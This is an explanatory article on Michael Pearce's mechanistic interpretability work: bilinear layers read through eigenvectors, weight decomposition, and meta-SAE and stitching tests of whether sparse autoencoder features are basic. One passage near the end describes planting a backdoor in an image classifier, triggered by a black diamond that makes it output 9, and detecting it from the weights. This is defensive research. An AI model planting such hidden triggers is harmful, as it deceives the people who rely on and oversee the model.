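# Michael Pearce on weight-based interpretability and the decomposition of sparse autoencoder features

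## Who is Michael Pearce, and what problem does he work on?

Michael T. Pearce is a physicist who works on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain step by step how a trained neural network turns its inputs into its outputs. He did his doctorate on the theory of evolving ecosystems, was working in AI safety research by 2024, and works at Goodfire, a research company that uses interpretability to understand and design AI systems. In his machine-learning papers, he and his co-authors study two connected questions. The first is whether anyone can read a network's computation from its weights, the numbers set by training. The second is whether the parts that researchers find when they break up a network's internal state are basic or can be broken up further.

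Anyone with a copy of a neural network can read every number in it and recompute every step it takes for any input. It is much harder to work out from those numbers what the network has learned to do, and nobody has fully done so for a large network. Developers design the training process, but that process produces the mechanism, so a network can work very well without anyone understanding it. People who want to predict how it will behave on untried inputs, or who have to monitor it in use, have good reason to want more than a record of its past behaviour.

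### Weights, activations and neurons

A network's weights are the numbers set during training, and they stay the same whatever the input. Activations are the numbers the network computes internally for a particular input, so they change with every sentence or image.

Much of the computation happens in MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. A standard MLP layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and then multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers in the middle are the layer's neurons. A common nonlinear function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

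The layer would be easy to interpret without its nonlinear step, the ReLU. Its two matrix multiplications would combine into one, and each entry of the combined matrix would give the amount that a particular input adds to a particular output. With the ReLU, the effect of one input depends on the others. For example, a neuron might compute max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), where each input is either 0 or 1. The weight on x₁ is 1, but raising x₁ from 0 to 1 has no effect when x₂ is 0 and switches the neuron on when x₂ is 1. A real layer has thousands of inputs, and dozens more layers follow it.

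Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) give two reasons in *Weight-based Decomposition* why the nonlinear function makes MLP layers hard to interpret. It creates complicated interactions between input features, typically of all orders (pairs, triples and so on). It also acts on each neuron separately, so analysts cannot replace the neurons with more convenient combinations of them and still do the algebra. Interpretability researchers have therefore tended to treat MLP layers as irreducible, and have understood them well only in special cases, such as small networks that solve mathematical problems.

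Being tied to neurons is a problem partly because not every neuron has a single clear role. In a well-known example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The usual explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. A space with a thousand dimensions can hold only a thousand directions that are exactly perpendicular to each other, but it can hold many more that are nearly perpendicular. If few concepts are present at once, a network can represent each concept with its own direction and have only a little interference between them. Each neuron then helps represent many concepts, so the set of things it responds to looks arbitrary.

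Researchers at Pearce's own company now dispute that explanation. Nick Cammarata was one of the two researchers who found the circuit that first illustrated superposition, but in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* he now argues that the field misread its founding evidence. He attributes most of the mess in the old image model to its architecture and to weak tools. With ordinary architectural improvements and no change in size or training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer become easy to interpret. A companion study by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, examined the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they targeted raised the model's loss by only 2.9%, and most neurons had either a single role or one that far outweighed the rest. They still found some genuinely polysemantic neurons.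 In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praised the work but pointed out that nobody outside the big laboratories can tell whether the techniques carry over to models with unpublished architectures.

Pearce did not write either Goodfire piece, but the argument is relevant to his work because two of his main papers examine sparse autoencoders, which became popular largely as a way to deal with polysemantic neurons.

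### Sparse autoencoders

That tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It rebuilds each set of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. According to Goodfire's *Can SAEs capture neural geometry*, the early hope was that each direction would be a single concept, and that the size of the activation along it would correspond to something like intensity or confidence.

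An SAE has two halves. Write x for a list of d activations taken from some point in the network. The encoder computes

z = ReLU(Ex + b),

a longer list of m numbers, most of which come out as zero. Each of the m entries is a latent. The decoder then computes the reconstruction

x̂ = Dz + c.

Column i of the matrix D is the decoder direction of latent i, the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction when active. The dictionary size, m, is often many times larger than d.

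Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the following quantity small on average over a very large number of activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is λ times the total latent activity. Without the penalty, an SAE with a big enough dictionary could copy its input perfectly without explaining anything about it. Trainers usually fix every decoder direction at length 1, since otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions, with no change to the reconstruction. Some designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest latents on each input.

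Researchers usually measure sparsity by L0, the average number of latents active on an input, whichever design they use. A lower L0 gives a shorter explanation of each input, but it normally makes the reconstruction less accurate if the dictionary size stays fixed.

To find out what a latent, an entry in a dictionary, stands for, researchers look at the inputs that activate it most and try to name what those inputs have in common. The concept they arrive at is called a feature, which is an interpretation of the latent and can be wrong.

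As a toy example, suppose a network represents coloured shapes, with three colours and three shapes making nine combinations. Its activations for a blue square are the sum of a "blue" direction and a "square" direction, which are perpendicular and each have length 1. An SAE with six latents can learn one for each colour and one for each shape. Two latents are then active on every image, so L0 is 2 and the penalty is 2λ.

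An SAE with nine latents can give each combination of colour and shape its own latent. The "blue square" direction lies halfway between blue and square, and an activation of √2 along it reconstructs the blue square exactly. L0 drops to 1 and the penalty to about 1.41λ. Both dictionaries reconstruct every image perfectly, so the nine-latent one has the lower training loss, even though the network itself works with colours and shapes and none of the nine latents stands for "blue".

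Researchers call this feature splitting: one broad latent in a small SAE ("square") is replaced by several narrower ones in a larger SAE ("blue square", "red square", "green square"). Sometimes a larger dictionary reveals a real distinction that the smaller one had blurred, but in the toy case the split is an artefact of how the penalty counts latents. This is easy to judge in the toy case because the true directions are known in advance, which they never are in a real language model. In response to this difficulty, Pearce and his co-authors ask in their SAE papers whether latents break down into simpler ones, whether any dictionary size is the right one, and whether an explanation's length in bits is a better guide than L0.

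SAEs have a further limitation, whatever the dictionary size, because they describe activations. In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) object that such methods describe which features are present, but not how the network forms them or how they affect later computation. Researchers had tried to fill this gap with approximations, such as using gradients to estimate how strongly one latent influences another, or training another network to imitate the MLP layer. These approximations depend on a dataset of example inputs and may fail on inputs unlike those in it. After training, the weights determine the network's response to every input, whether or not it is in the dataset. Pearce and his co-authors therefore study networks with a different kind of MLP layer, the bilinear layer, whose weights an analyst can decompose directly.

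### From ecology to interpretability

Pearce has a doctorate in theoretical physics from Stanford. It dealt with the dynamics of evolving populations and complex ecosystems, according to *Michael Pearce*, a profile by MATS, the research programme he later joined. In *Spatiotemporal ecological chaos enables gradual evolutionary diversification without niches or tradeoffs*, an *eLife* paper on this subject, Mahadevan, Pearce and colleagues (2023) start from the puzzle of why many closely related strains of microbes live side by side when survival of the fittest ought to drive almost all of them extinct.

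Their model gives each strain a growth rate that depends on the abundance of every other strain, through a large matrix of pairwise interactions. As with viruses and bacteria, if strain A does well against strain B, then B does badly against A. A strain that becomes common therefore helps the strains that do well against it to grow, and then crashes, so the community goes through chaotic booms and busts. On a single island, most strains would soon die out. With many islands and a little migration between them, the booms happen at different times, and migrants from one island can rescue a strain that is failing on another. When the researchers slowly introduced new strains one at a time, a community that started out diverse enough kept diversifying without limit. It also kept diversifying, though more and more slowly, when some strains had a general advantage over others, as long as very large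 advantages were rare enough.

The work on bilinear layers also centres on a matrix of pairwise interactions. This may be a coincidence, but it suggests why a physicist with this training would find such a layer appealing.

The bilinear work began at AI Safety Camp, a programme where newcomers to the field do research in teams. In summer 2024 Pearce joined MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which pairs new researchers with established ones, and his cohort spent ten weeks on research in Berkeley. His mentor was Lee Sharkey, then at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. Sharkey had suggested in 2023 that bilinear layers might be intrinsically interpretable. MATS lists three projects from Pearce's time there: taking apart more interpretable transformer architectures, finding interpretable features inside SAE latents, and using information theory to choose an SAE's settings. Both bilinear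 papers of 2024 list him as "Independent", so he seems to have had no institutional post in this period.

He has since joined Goodfire, where he applies interpretability to scientific models. In April 2026 the company published two pieces of research he worked on with Thomas Dooms, his co-author on both bilinear papers. *Covariance-based Sequence Pooling* (10 April), by Dooms, Nicholas Wang and Pearce, is about how to condense a model's activations over a whole gene. *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions* (14 April) lists Pearce first among thirteen researchers, who used Evo 2, a model that predicts DNA sequences, to judge which mutations cause disease.

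### The record of his views

Pearce has published almost all his work on these questions with co-authors. The index ML Anthology has four distinct machine-learning papers under his name from 2024 and 2025, all co-authored. His profile on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical AI safety research, lists a single post, Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues (2024), *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, of which he is one of three joint first authors. The claims in these papers are therefore not necessarily his personal opinions. The longer bilinear paper is unusual in listing individual contributions. Pearce did most of the analysis of image models trained on handwritten digits and contributed ideas throughout, while Dooms worked on the language models and was responsible for the code.

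His only solo writing is a few short, technical comments on LessWrong, a discussion site that overlaps with the Alignment Forum. The Alignment Forum collects them under the heading *All of Michael Pearce's Comments + Replies*. The most substantial one is about feature absorption, a fault in which a general latent fails to activate on some inputs that a more specific latent covers. For example, a latent for "words that begin with S" may not activate on "snake" because the "snake" latent already includes the S direction. As what he called a "hacky solution", Pearce proposed comparing the inputs that score highest along the latent's encoder direction with those that score highest along its decoder direction, and treating any discrepancy as a sign of absorption.

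He reasoned that the encoder leaves out activity that other latents account for better, so its list makes sense only in the context of the whole dictionary. The decoder's list does not depend on which other latents the SAE has learned, but it may mix several meanings, especially among weak activations. A researcher who posts as chanind liked the idea but doubted that it went far enough, because absorption leaves both the encoder and decoder directions as mixtures of features. Comparing them might therefore detect absorption without recovering the unmixed feature.

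In another comment, Pearce discussed a proposal to give an SAE a lookup table of features already known to matter, such as individual words, so that it doesn't have to learn to detect them. He asked whether the table could hold features found by an SAE earlier in the network, which would let researchers follow one feature from layer to layer. Dooms, who defended the proposal in the thread, thought it could, and that the trick might be repeated at every layer. Pearce also questioned a method for measuring a model's complexity from the shape of the loss around its trained weights. His objection was that its authors had framed it in terms of local minima, whereas saddle points, from which some direction still leads downhill, are much more likely in very high-dimensional spaces. Daniel Murfet, who works on the method, replied that it seems to work at saddle points in practice but that the theory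 does not yet cover them.

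## How can a layer's computation be read from its weights?

Gradients and transcoders, the two common ways of tracing SAE latents through an MLP layer, are approximations that can be inaccurate. Gradients measure the effect of a small change to one input, and in a nonlinear layer a larger change may have a quite different effect. Transcoders, which imitate the layer using a wide network with sparse latents, may match it closely only on text similar to their training data.

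Pearce and colleagues want to find circuits in the weights, partly because they hope to get guarantees about a circuit's accuracy. By measuring the weights that a circuit leaves out, researchers might be able to prove a limit on how far the layer's output can differ from the circuit's prediction.

Reading a layer's computation from its weights calls for a layer without an activation function, because the only way to find out what a ReLU will do is to give it an input (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024, *Bilinear Decomposition*).

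### From weights to eigenvectors

The idea of using bilinear layers for this purpose comes from Sharkey's *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (2023), which contains no experiments. Sharkey showed that a bilinear layer's output, unlike a standard MLP layer's, is always a sum of contributions from pairs of features, so researchers can study each pair separately and add up the results. He also hoped that researchers could understand features through the rules that build them, since a large network might represent far too many features for anyone to list. People can understand a computer program in a similar way, by reading its code without listing everything it might ever do.

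Pearce, Dooms and Rigg turned the idea into a working method in their paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024. The longer paper, written with José Oramas and Sharkey, appeared at another conference, ICLR, in 2025.

A bilinear layer multiplies its input x by two weight matrices, W and V, and then multiplies the two results together entry by entry:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx).

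Consider a single entry of g(x), and let w and v be the matching rows of W and V. The entry equals

(w·x)(v·x) = xᵀ(wvᵀ)x.

Here wvᵀ is the interaction matrix for that entry, a square table with a row and a column for each input. The number in row i and column j is the weight on the product xᵢxⱼ.

Since xᵢxⱼ and xⱼxᵢ are equal, only the sum of their two weights affects the output. Analysts can therefore replace both weights with their average, which makes the matrix symmetric without changing the output. This discards the antisymmetric part of the matrix, which always contributes zero. The symmetric form is useful because it has real eigenvalues and perpendicular eigenvectors.

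Usually the interesting thing is a direction in the layer's output, such as the direction that raises an image model's score for the digit 5, and not a single entry. The interaction matrix for a direction, Q, is a weighted sum of the matrices for the entries. If Q has eigenvectors q₁, q₂, … of length 1 and eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …, the output along that direction is

xᵀQx = λ₁(q₁·x)² + λ₂(q₂·x)² + …

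Each eigenvector is a pattern in the input. The layer's output is a sum with one term per pattern, equal to the square of how strongly the input matches the pattern, multiplied by the eigenvalue. This formula is exact and can be derived from the weights without any data. If most eigenvalues are close to zero, a few patterns explain nearly all of the output.

The simplest example is a layer that computes g = x₁x₂. Its symmetric interaction matrix has 0 on the diagonal and 1/2 in the other two places. One eigenvector is (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue +1/2, and the other is (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue −1/2. The output is therefore

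½ · (x₁ + x₂)²/2 − ½ · (x₁ − x₂)²/2.

| x₁, x₂ | Positive term | Negative term | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The layer is an AND gate. If only one input is on, it matches both patterns equally and the two terms cancel. If both are on, the negative term is zero and only the positive term remains. The ReLU neuron max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) gives the same outputs for all four combinations of on and off inputs, but in this layer the interaction between the inputs is written in the matrix.

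The same formula might also be used to guarantee a limit on a circuit's error. If the circuit keeps the largest eigenvalues and every discarded one is smaller than ε in absolute value, the discarded terms can change the output by at most ε‖x‖² for any input x. Pearce and colleagues suggest that bounds of this kind are plausible but don't prove any for a trained model, and a bound for one layer would still have to be extended through all the layers after it.

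### What the method finds in images

Pearce did most of the image analysis. He and his co-authors trained small models, each with a single bilinear layer between a linear embedding and a linear readout, on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes). The readout gives a natural output direction for each class, and analysts can display each eigenvector as a picture.

Many of the eigenvectors make sense when viewed as images. For the digit 5, the top two positive eigenvectors match the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two match the bottom of the digit. The negative ones are harder to read, but they include an upward curve at the top right, where a 5 should have its horizontal stroke. For clothes, the eigenvectors match edges, such as the gap between trouser legs. Only a few of the 512 eigenvalues for each class are large. In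 the earlier workshop experiments, Pearce and colleagues kept only ten eigenvectors per digit, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

The patterns are also stable across training runs. When the researchers trained models of the same size from different random starting points, the top eigenvectors had a cosine similarity of between 0.8 and 0.9, where 1 means identical. This suggests that the patterns are not accidents of a particular run.

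Eigenvectors can also make overfitting visible. Without regularisation, they have large weights on odd pixels near the edge of the image, where digits rarely reach. Adding random noise to the training images removed most of these weights and made the patterns look more like digits. A moderate amount of noise gave the best test accuracy, 98.1%. According to the paper's main text, noise also reduces the number of important eigenvectors, but in the appendix's measurements noise increases that number, while weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduces it.

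Pearce and his co-authors also tried a task with a known answer, taken from a challenge that Stephen Casper set in 2023. A model had learned to sort digit images into "true" and "false" by a secret rule, which contestants had to work out. An image was "true" if it resembled a particular "1" or the photographic negative of that "1". Earlier solvers had needed several methods, the original dataset and a hint. Pearce and his co-authors trained a bilinear model on the same task and found a single large eigenvalue, whose eigenvector was a picture of that "1".

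The result is neat, but the task suits the method unusually well. Squaring q·x gives a pattern and its opposite the same score, which is almost exactly the secret rule. The researchers also had to train a new model because their method doesn't work on the challenge's model.

The eigenvectors also have a causal role. The researchers built masks from the weights alone, and these masks made models misread digits far more often than scrambled versions did.

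### What it finds in language models

Dooms did the language work, which uses bilinear transformers with SAEs trained on the inputs and outputs of their MLP layers. The interaction matrix for a given output latent has a row and a column for each input latent, and shows which pairs of input latents activate that output latent.

The main example comes from a six-layer model with 33 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. One output latent, which the paper calls "not-good", activates on negations and makes words such as "good", "safe" and "nice" more likely to come next. Its strongest interactions are between latents for negation and latents that promote words such as "bad". Neither kind has much effect alone, but when both are active, the layer changes the prediction from "bad" to "good".

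The interaction matrix resembles the one for the AND gate in the worked example. Two of its eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, are much larger in magnitude than the rest and close to equal and opposite. A sentiment latent by itself matches both eigenvectors about equally, so their contributions cancel. When a negation is added, the input matches the positive eigenvector more than the negative one. Activations predicted from these two eigenvectors have a correlation of 0.66 with the output latent's actual activations, or 0.76 on inputs where it is active.

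Pearce and colleagues admit that they cherry-picked this circuit, so their results for output latents in general are more important evidence. They tested three models, the largest with 335 million parameters, and compared each latent's true activation with an estimate from its top eigenvectors. The average correlation was about 0.65 with one eigenvector, and most latents exceeded 0.75 with two. These figures cover only inputs on which the latent was active, and Pearce and colleagues say the fit is generally worse on other inputs.

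The fit also depends heavily on how long the SAE was trained. In one test, sixteen times as much training raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, while the SAE's reconstruction error barely improved, from 0.17 to 0.15. The authors suspect a hidden transition near the end of training. The simple structure appears only for output directions from a well-trained SAE, so it isn't a property of the weights alone.

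### Are bilinear layers a drop-in replacement?

Pearce and his co-authors call bilinear layers "an interpretable drop-in replacement for current activation functions". Their interpretability would matter little for real systems if they made models worse. Their main competitor is SwiGLU, which also multiplies two linear functions of the input but first passes one of them through a smooth nonlinear curve.

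In their own test, on models of about 30 million parameters, the bilinear version reached a loss of 1.337 and the SwiGLU version reached 1.321 after the same number of passes through the data. SwiGLU needed 6% fewer passes to reach the bilinear model's loss. With equal training time, the gap almost disappeared because the bilinear layer is faster to compute.

Logan Riggs (2026), in *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, repeated the comparison at about 500 million parameters and found that the two layers performed about equally well. A model that also used bilinear attention needed about 4% more training data to reach the same loss. The same replacements did much worse in smaller models. Riggs suspects this was because other people had tuned the training settings for standard models of that size, but he has not measured how the comparison changes with scale.

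Developers might also convert a model they already have. Setting β, a parameter of SwiGLU's curve, to zero makes the curve a straight line, so they can lower β gradually while the model continues to train. Pearce and colleagues did this with TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, and tried only one schedule for lowering β. After 400 million tokens of extra training, the model's loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained on the same data without the change, and the gap was still shrinking.

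So the claim is fairly well supported for small models, and there is some evidence for it at a billion parameters. Leading models are far larger, and those with published designs, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3, use SwiGLU, so the exact method can't be applied to them unless they are modified first. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025), which describes a bilinear base model as an unconventional choice, instead approximates an ordinary MLP layer with a quadratic function and finds the eigenvectors of that function, so the analysis is no longer exact.

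### Where the method runs out

The most awkward limitation is that someone has to choose the output direction. In a shallow image model, the readout supplies it. In the middle of a deep language model, the researchers take it from an SAE, which they trained on a dataset. The weights still determine how the inputs combine, but the direction comes from activations, so the analysis keeps part of the dependence on data that the researchers object to. They can also use a form of singular value decomposition to find the layer's most important directions without choosing any in advance. On MNIST, the top direction separated digits with a strong vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a strong horizontal one, mainly 5. The results were no easier to interpret than those for individual digits.

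An eigenvector can also have more than one meaning. Eigenvectors must be perpendicular, but a network's features may not be, so one feature can be spread over several eigenvectors, or several features can share one. In the workshop paper, the top eigenvector for the word "swim" in a small story model responded both to "love to", which a verb might follow, and to text about putting on clothes, where "swim" begins "swimsuit".

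Deeper models are harder to decompose because the number of eigenvectors multiplies with every layer. Pearce and colleagues decomposed a two-layer digit model by treating each second-layer eigenvector as an output direction for the first layer. This gave a plausible account of how the model tells a real 6 from a near miss, with sharp strokes counting for the digit and vague 6-like shapes counting against it. At a width of 300, however, two layers give up to 90,000 eigenvectors per digit, and three give up to 27 million.

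In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms and Gauderis (2025) addressed this problem with χ-nets, which are stacks of bilinear layers that an algorithm simplifies as a whole. They report that χ-nets match the accuracy of comparable standard networks, but call the results preliminary.

*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026, with Dooms and Riggs as senior authors) uses whole-model algebra to measure how alike two models are without running either. This is possible if every layer is bilinear or similar, because the weights then define one large polynomial. The score is 1 only if the models compute the same function, up to a positive scale factor. To test it, the researchers gave an image classifier a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. They trained it to label any picture containing a small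 black diamond as a 9. Comparing outputs on clean images missed the change, but the weight-based score detected it and traced it to the 9s. This is the best support so far for the argument that weights can reveal what a dataset misses. Detecting a change this way requires a copy of the model from before the change, as well as the special architecture.

The area is still small. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) finds only three substantive works on interpretability and rates it as less developed than every other topic covered except tokenization. Even in fully bilinear transformers, researchers still struggle to reverse-engineer language tasks.

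### Decomposing ordinary weights

Sharkey, whose note started this line of work, has since pursued a different approach at Goodfire. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) make the same complaint about activation-based methods. They argue that a transcoder has a different mathematical form from the layer it imitates, so it may compute the same outputs in a different way. But they keep the standard architecture and split its weights into simple parts.

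Each part is a rank-one matrix, which reads one direction from its input and writes one direction to its output. Training pushes the parts to add up to the original weights, with only a few mattering on any given input. The rest should be removable, fully or partly and in any combination, without changing the model's output. To enforce this, training searches for the most damaging combination of removals and penalises the decomposition if the output changes.

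They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The resulting decomposition had about 10,000 parts in use, and an average of 205 mattered at each position in the text. Unlike the bilinear method, it also works on attention layers. It had no clear lead over transcoders when the researchers trained and tested the methods on the same range of objectives, although at first it had seemed to give a more accurate reconstruction for the same number of active parts. The decomposition is also not fully robust. A short search for damaging removals found only ones that did limited harm, but a search sixteen times longer found removals that wrecked the model's output, even though they involved only parts that were supposed not to matter.

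Others have tried to make the approach more efficient or extend it to larger models. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) recovers only the parts that process a chosen set of data, which takes much less computing power. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) reaches models as large as Qwen-3-8B by learning the weight components together with features of the activations.

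All these methods learn their parts from data, so unlike the bilinear method they depend on a dataset, but they work on ordinary models. They also leave the activation function in place. Bushnaq and colleagues can trace which parts influence which others, but they acknowledge that they haven't explained how the parts combine at a nonlinear neuron. Their first measurements, which they admit are crude, suggest that most pairs interact only weakly. In a bilinear layer, the interaction matrix describes exactly how the parts combine.

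## Are the features that sparse autoencoders find basic units?

The bilinear analysis of language models takes its output directions from SAEs, so its circuits are only as basic as the latents they connect. Many researchers have hoped that SAEs would eventually list every feature in a model, which assumes that there is one correct list. Paulo and Belrose (2025) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that such a list might let people check safety properties, including whether a model will ever lie.

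*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) defines a set of units as canonical if it is unique (there are no alternative versions of it), complete (it includes every necessary feature) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). Leask and Bussmann led the work, and Pearce is the third author.

Being atomic is a stronger condition than being monosemantic, which only means that a latent responds to one clear concept. In the toy example of coloured shapes, a "blue square" latent is monosemantic but not atomic.

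### Taking a latent apart

In an August 2024 post, Bussmann and colleagues introduced the meta-SAE to test whether SAE features are atomic. A meta-SAE is trained on the decoder directions of another SAE, without any text. It rebuilds each direction as a sum of a few directions from its own, smaller dictionary, whose entries are called meta-latents.

They started from an SAE with 49,152 latents, which they had trained on layer 8 activations from GPT-2 Small, an old language model. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and represented each latent with about four of them. There were about 21 latents for every meta-latent, so the meta-SAE couldn't dedicate one to each latent and had to learn directions that many latents share.

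The best-known example is a latent for Albert Einstein. Its meta-latents stand for science and scientists, prominent figures, space and astronomy, German names and words, electricity and energy, and words starting with a capital E. Other decompositions are less tidy. The latent for the Android operating system splits into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

Bussmann and colleagues think that the sparsity penalty explains this. Einstein is always German and always a physicist, so the penalty is lowest when one latent represents a mention of him by adding all of these directions. A "blue square" latent lowers the penalty for the same reason.

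To test the decompositions more widely, Leask and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write descriptions of latents and meta-latents. They then showed it the descriptions of one latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents they matched. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. So the decompositions are usually at least partly accurate, but the four wrong options were random latents, and a rough idea of the topic would often be enough to rule them out.

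The meta-SAE also explains only 55.47% of the variance in the decoder directions, so its decompositions miss almost half of the variation between latents. Bussmann and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that the unexplained part of the Einstein latent may be unique to Einstein or may itself be decomposable.

The researchers also used meta-latents to edit what GPT-2 predicts about cities. When they replaced the whole Tokyo latent with the Paris latent, the model favoured France, French, Europe and the euro. They then made a more selective edit by removing three meta-latents from Tokyo (for cities, names starting with T, and Japan) and adding one from Paris, for features of Romance languages such as accents. After this edit, the model favoured French and the euro but still placed Tokyo in Japan and Asia.

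The edit was only just selective. Before it, the log-probability of "Japan" was 5.8 higher than that of "France", and afterwards the gap was 1.0. The researchers found their successful edits by trying every combination of the two cities' meta-latents, and they could not produce many combinations of attributes. One edit moved Tokyo to France by adding a meta-latent for the letters "us", and they had no satisfactory explanation for this. They used only three cities and didn't measure whether the edits damaged the model in other ways, so the experiment shows little more than that meta-latents can have separate effects.

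### Would ideal latents come apart too?

One reader of the post doubted that a successful decomposition proves much. The reader argued that even if the latents were ideal, someone might be able to train a smaller meta-SAE that loses some information, as long as the data had rare events or properties that it could ignore without adding much error. The reader wanted a more mathematical account of what properties latents should have. One of the authors replied that the latents of an ideal SAE would have no structure relating them, so a meta-SAE would have nothing to find, but was not sure that such an SAE was possible or even desirable.

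That reply sets a demanding standard. A network might give two related concepts similar directions because it treats them similarly, without building either concept out of parts. A meta-SAE would find the shared component whether or not the network builds the concepts out of parts.

Another reader asked whether an ordinary SAE with 2,304 latents would find much the same directions. The reader expected a meta-SAE to learn finer distinctions among rare concepts, because it trains on every decoder direction equally often, whereas common concepts appear more often in an ordinary SAE's training data. An author found this plausible but had not checked it, and expected that other methods, including a smaller SAE, would also show that latents are not atomic.

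The evidence mostly supports the idea that the directions are similar. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from an ordinary SAE of similar size and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction became only slightly worse. But the two methods relate latents to each other differently. In the original post, Bussmann and colleagues linked pairs of latents that shared a component, and the links from meta-latents overlapped by only about 29% with those from an SAE with 3,072 latents.

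This makes the result more modest than the Einstein example suggests. Many latents in a large SAE are approximately combinations of directions that a small SAE also finds. The small SAE's directions may be closer to basic, but nothing shows that they can't be divided further. Bussmann and colleagues don't claim to have found the true basic units of the computation, and they say a meta-SAE with as many entries as the original SAE would learn the same latents.

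*MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) turned the test into a training method. While an SAE trains, a meta-SAE learns to rebuild its decoder directions, and the training penalizes each direction that is easy to rebuild. On GPT-2 Large, this reduced the average correlation between the activity of different latents by 7.5%. An automated interpretability score rose from 0.230 to 0.248, on a scale from −1 to 1, but the squared reconstruction error also rose, by 9.3%.

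These gains are small, and only 51.6% of matched latents scored higher than before. One of Levinson's main examples is a latent for the word "too", which the new method splits into the senses "excessively" and "also". The distinction is real, but both new latents score lower than the old one. Levinson also found that the strongest penalty increased the correlations it was supposed to reduce. He attributes this to the penalty forcing directions apart even when their similarity reflects real structure in the data, which is a good reason not to treat all shared structure as a fault.

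### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues tested whether a large SAE only divides up what a small one already contains, as feature splitting might suggest. They used eight GPT-2 SAEs, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and a method called "stitching", which means moving latents from one SAE into another. Each latent contributes separately to the reconstruction, so researchers can add or remove latents and measure the change in error.

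If adding a latent from the larger SAE reduces the error, it carries information that the smaller SAE lacks, and Leask and colleagues call it a novel latent. If adding a latent increases the error, the combined SAE is probably counting the same information twice. They call this a reconstruction latent, and it has to replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE.

Testing every combination would take too long, so they sort latents by cosine similarity. A latent counts as novel if its decoder direction has a similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller SAE. They chose this threshold as a rule of thumb after looking at how similarity related to the change in error. For two SAEs from Google's Gemma 2 2B, the best threshold was 0.4.

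Under this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the larger SAE were novel relative to the smaller SAE, which had 768. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its similarity to the closest directions in the smaller SAE is only about 0.3. Adding all the novel latents to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%.

The researchers then linked the remaining latents to their counterparts and swapped them in connected groups. The swaps almost always lowered L0. According to the main text, they also reduced the error on average, but the appendix describes them as generally increasing it. Both can be true if a few swaps reduced the error a lot. The researchers could gradually turn one SAE into the next larger one by adding novel latents and then swapping the rest.

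Some of the latents swapped in from the larger SAE were similar to several latents in the smaller one. This is what one would expect if the larger SAE had combined "blue" and "square" into one latent, and ordinary feature splitting wouldn't produce it.

Stitching gives good evidence that the smaller SAEs are incomplete, but it can't show that any SAE is complete. The error was still falling at the largest size, from 1.21 with 49,152 latents to 1.14 with 98,304. A larger SAE fills gaps but also adds combinations, so there is no obvious size at which to stop. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. They are unsure whether canonical units exist.

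### Do two training runs agree?

Uniqueness is easier to test, by training the same SAE twice from different random starting points. Leask and colleagues found that 94% of latents had a close match in another SAE of the same size. But Paulo and Belrose found matches for only 42% of latents in SAEs with about 32,000 latents on Pythia 160M, a small research model, and 30% in SAEs with 131,000 latents on the larger Llama 3 8B. Some of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret, so any single run misses features that a person would recognise.

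Much of the disagreement between these results seems to come from the type of SAE. Leask and colleagues trained their GPT-2 SAEs with a sparsity penalty, while Paulo and Belrose mainly used TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of latents active on each input. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared the two types in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in 5% or fewer. For SAEs with a sparsity penalty and similar L0, the figures were 81% and 0.3%, but these SAEs explained only 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for the TopK SAEs.

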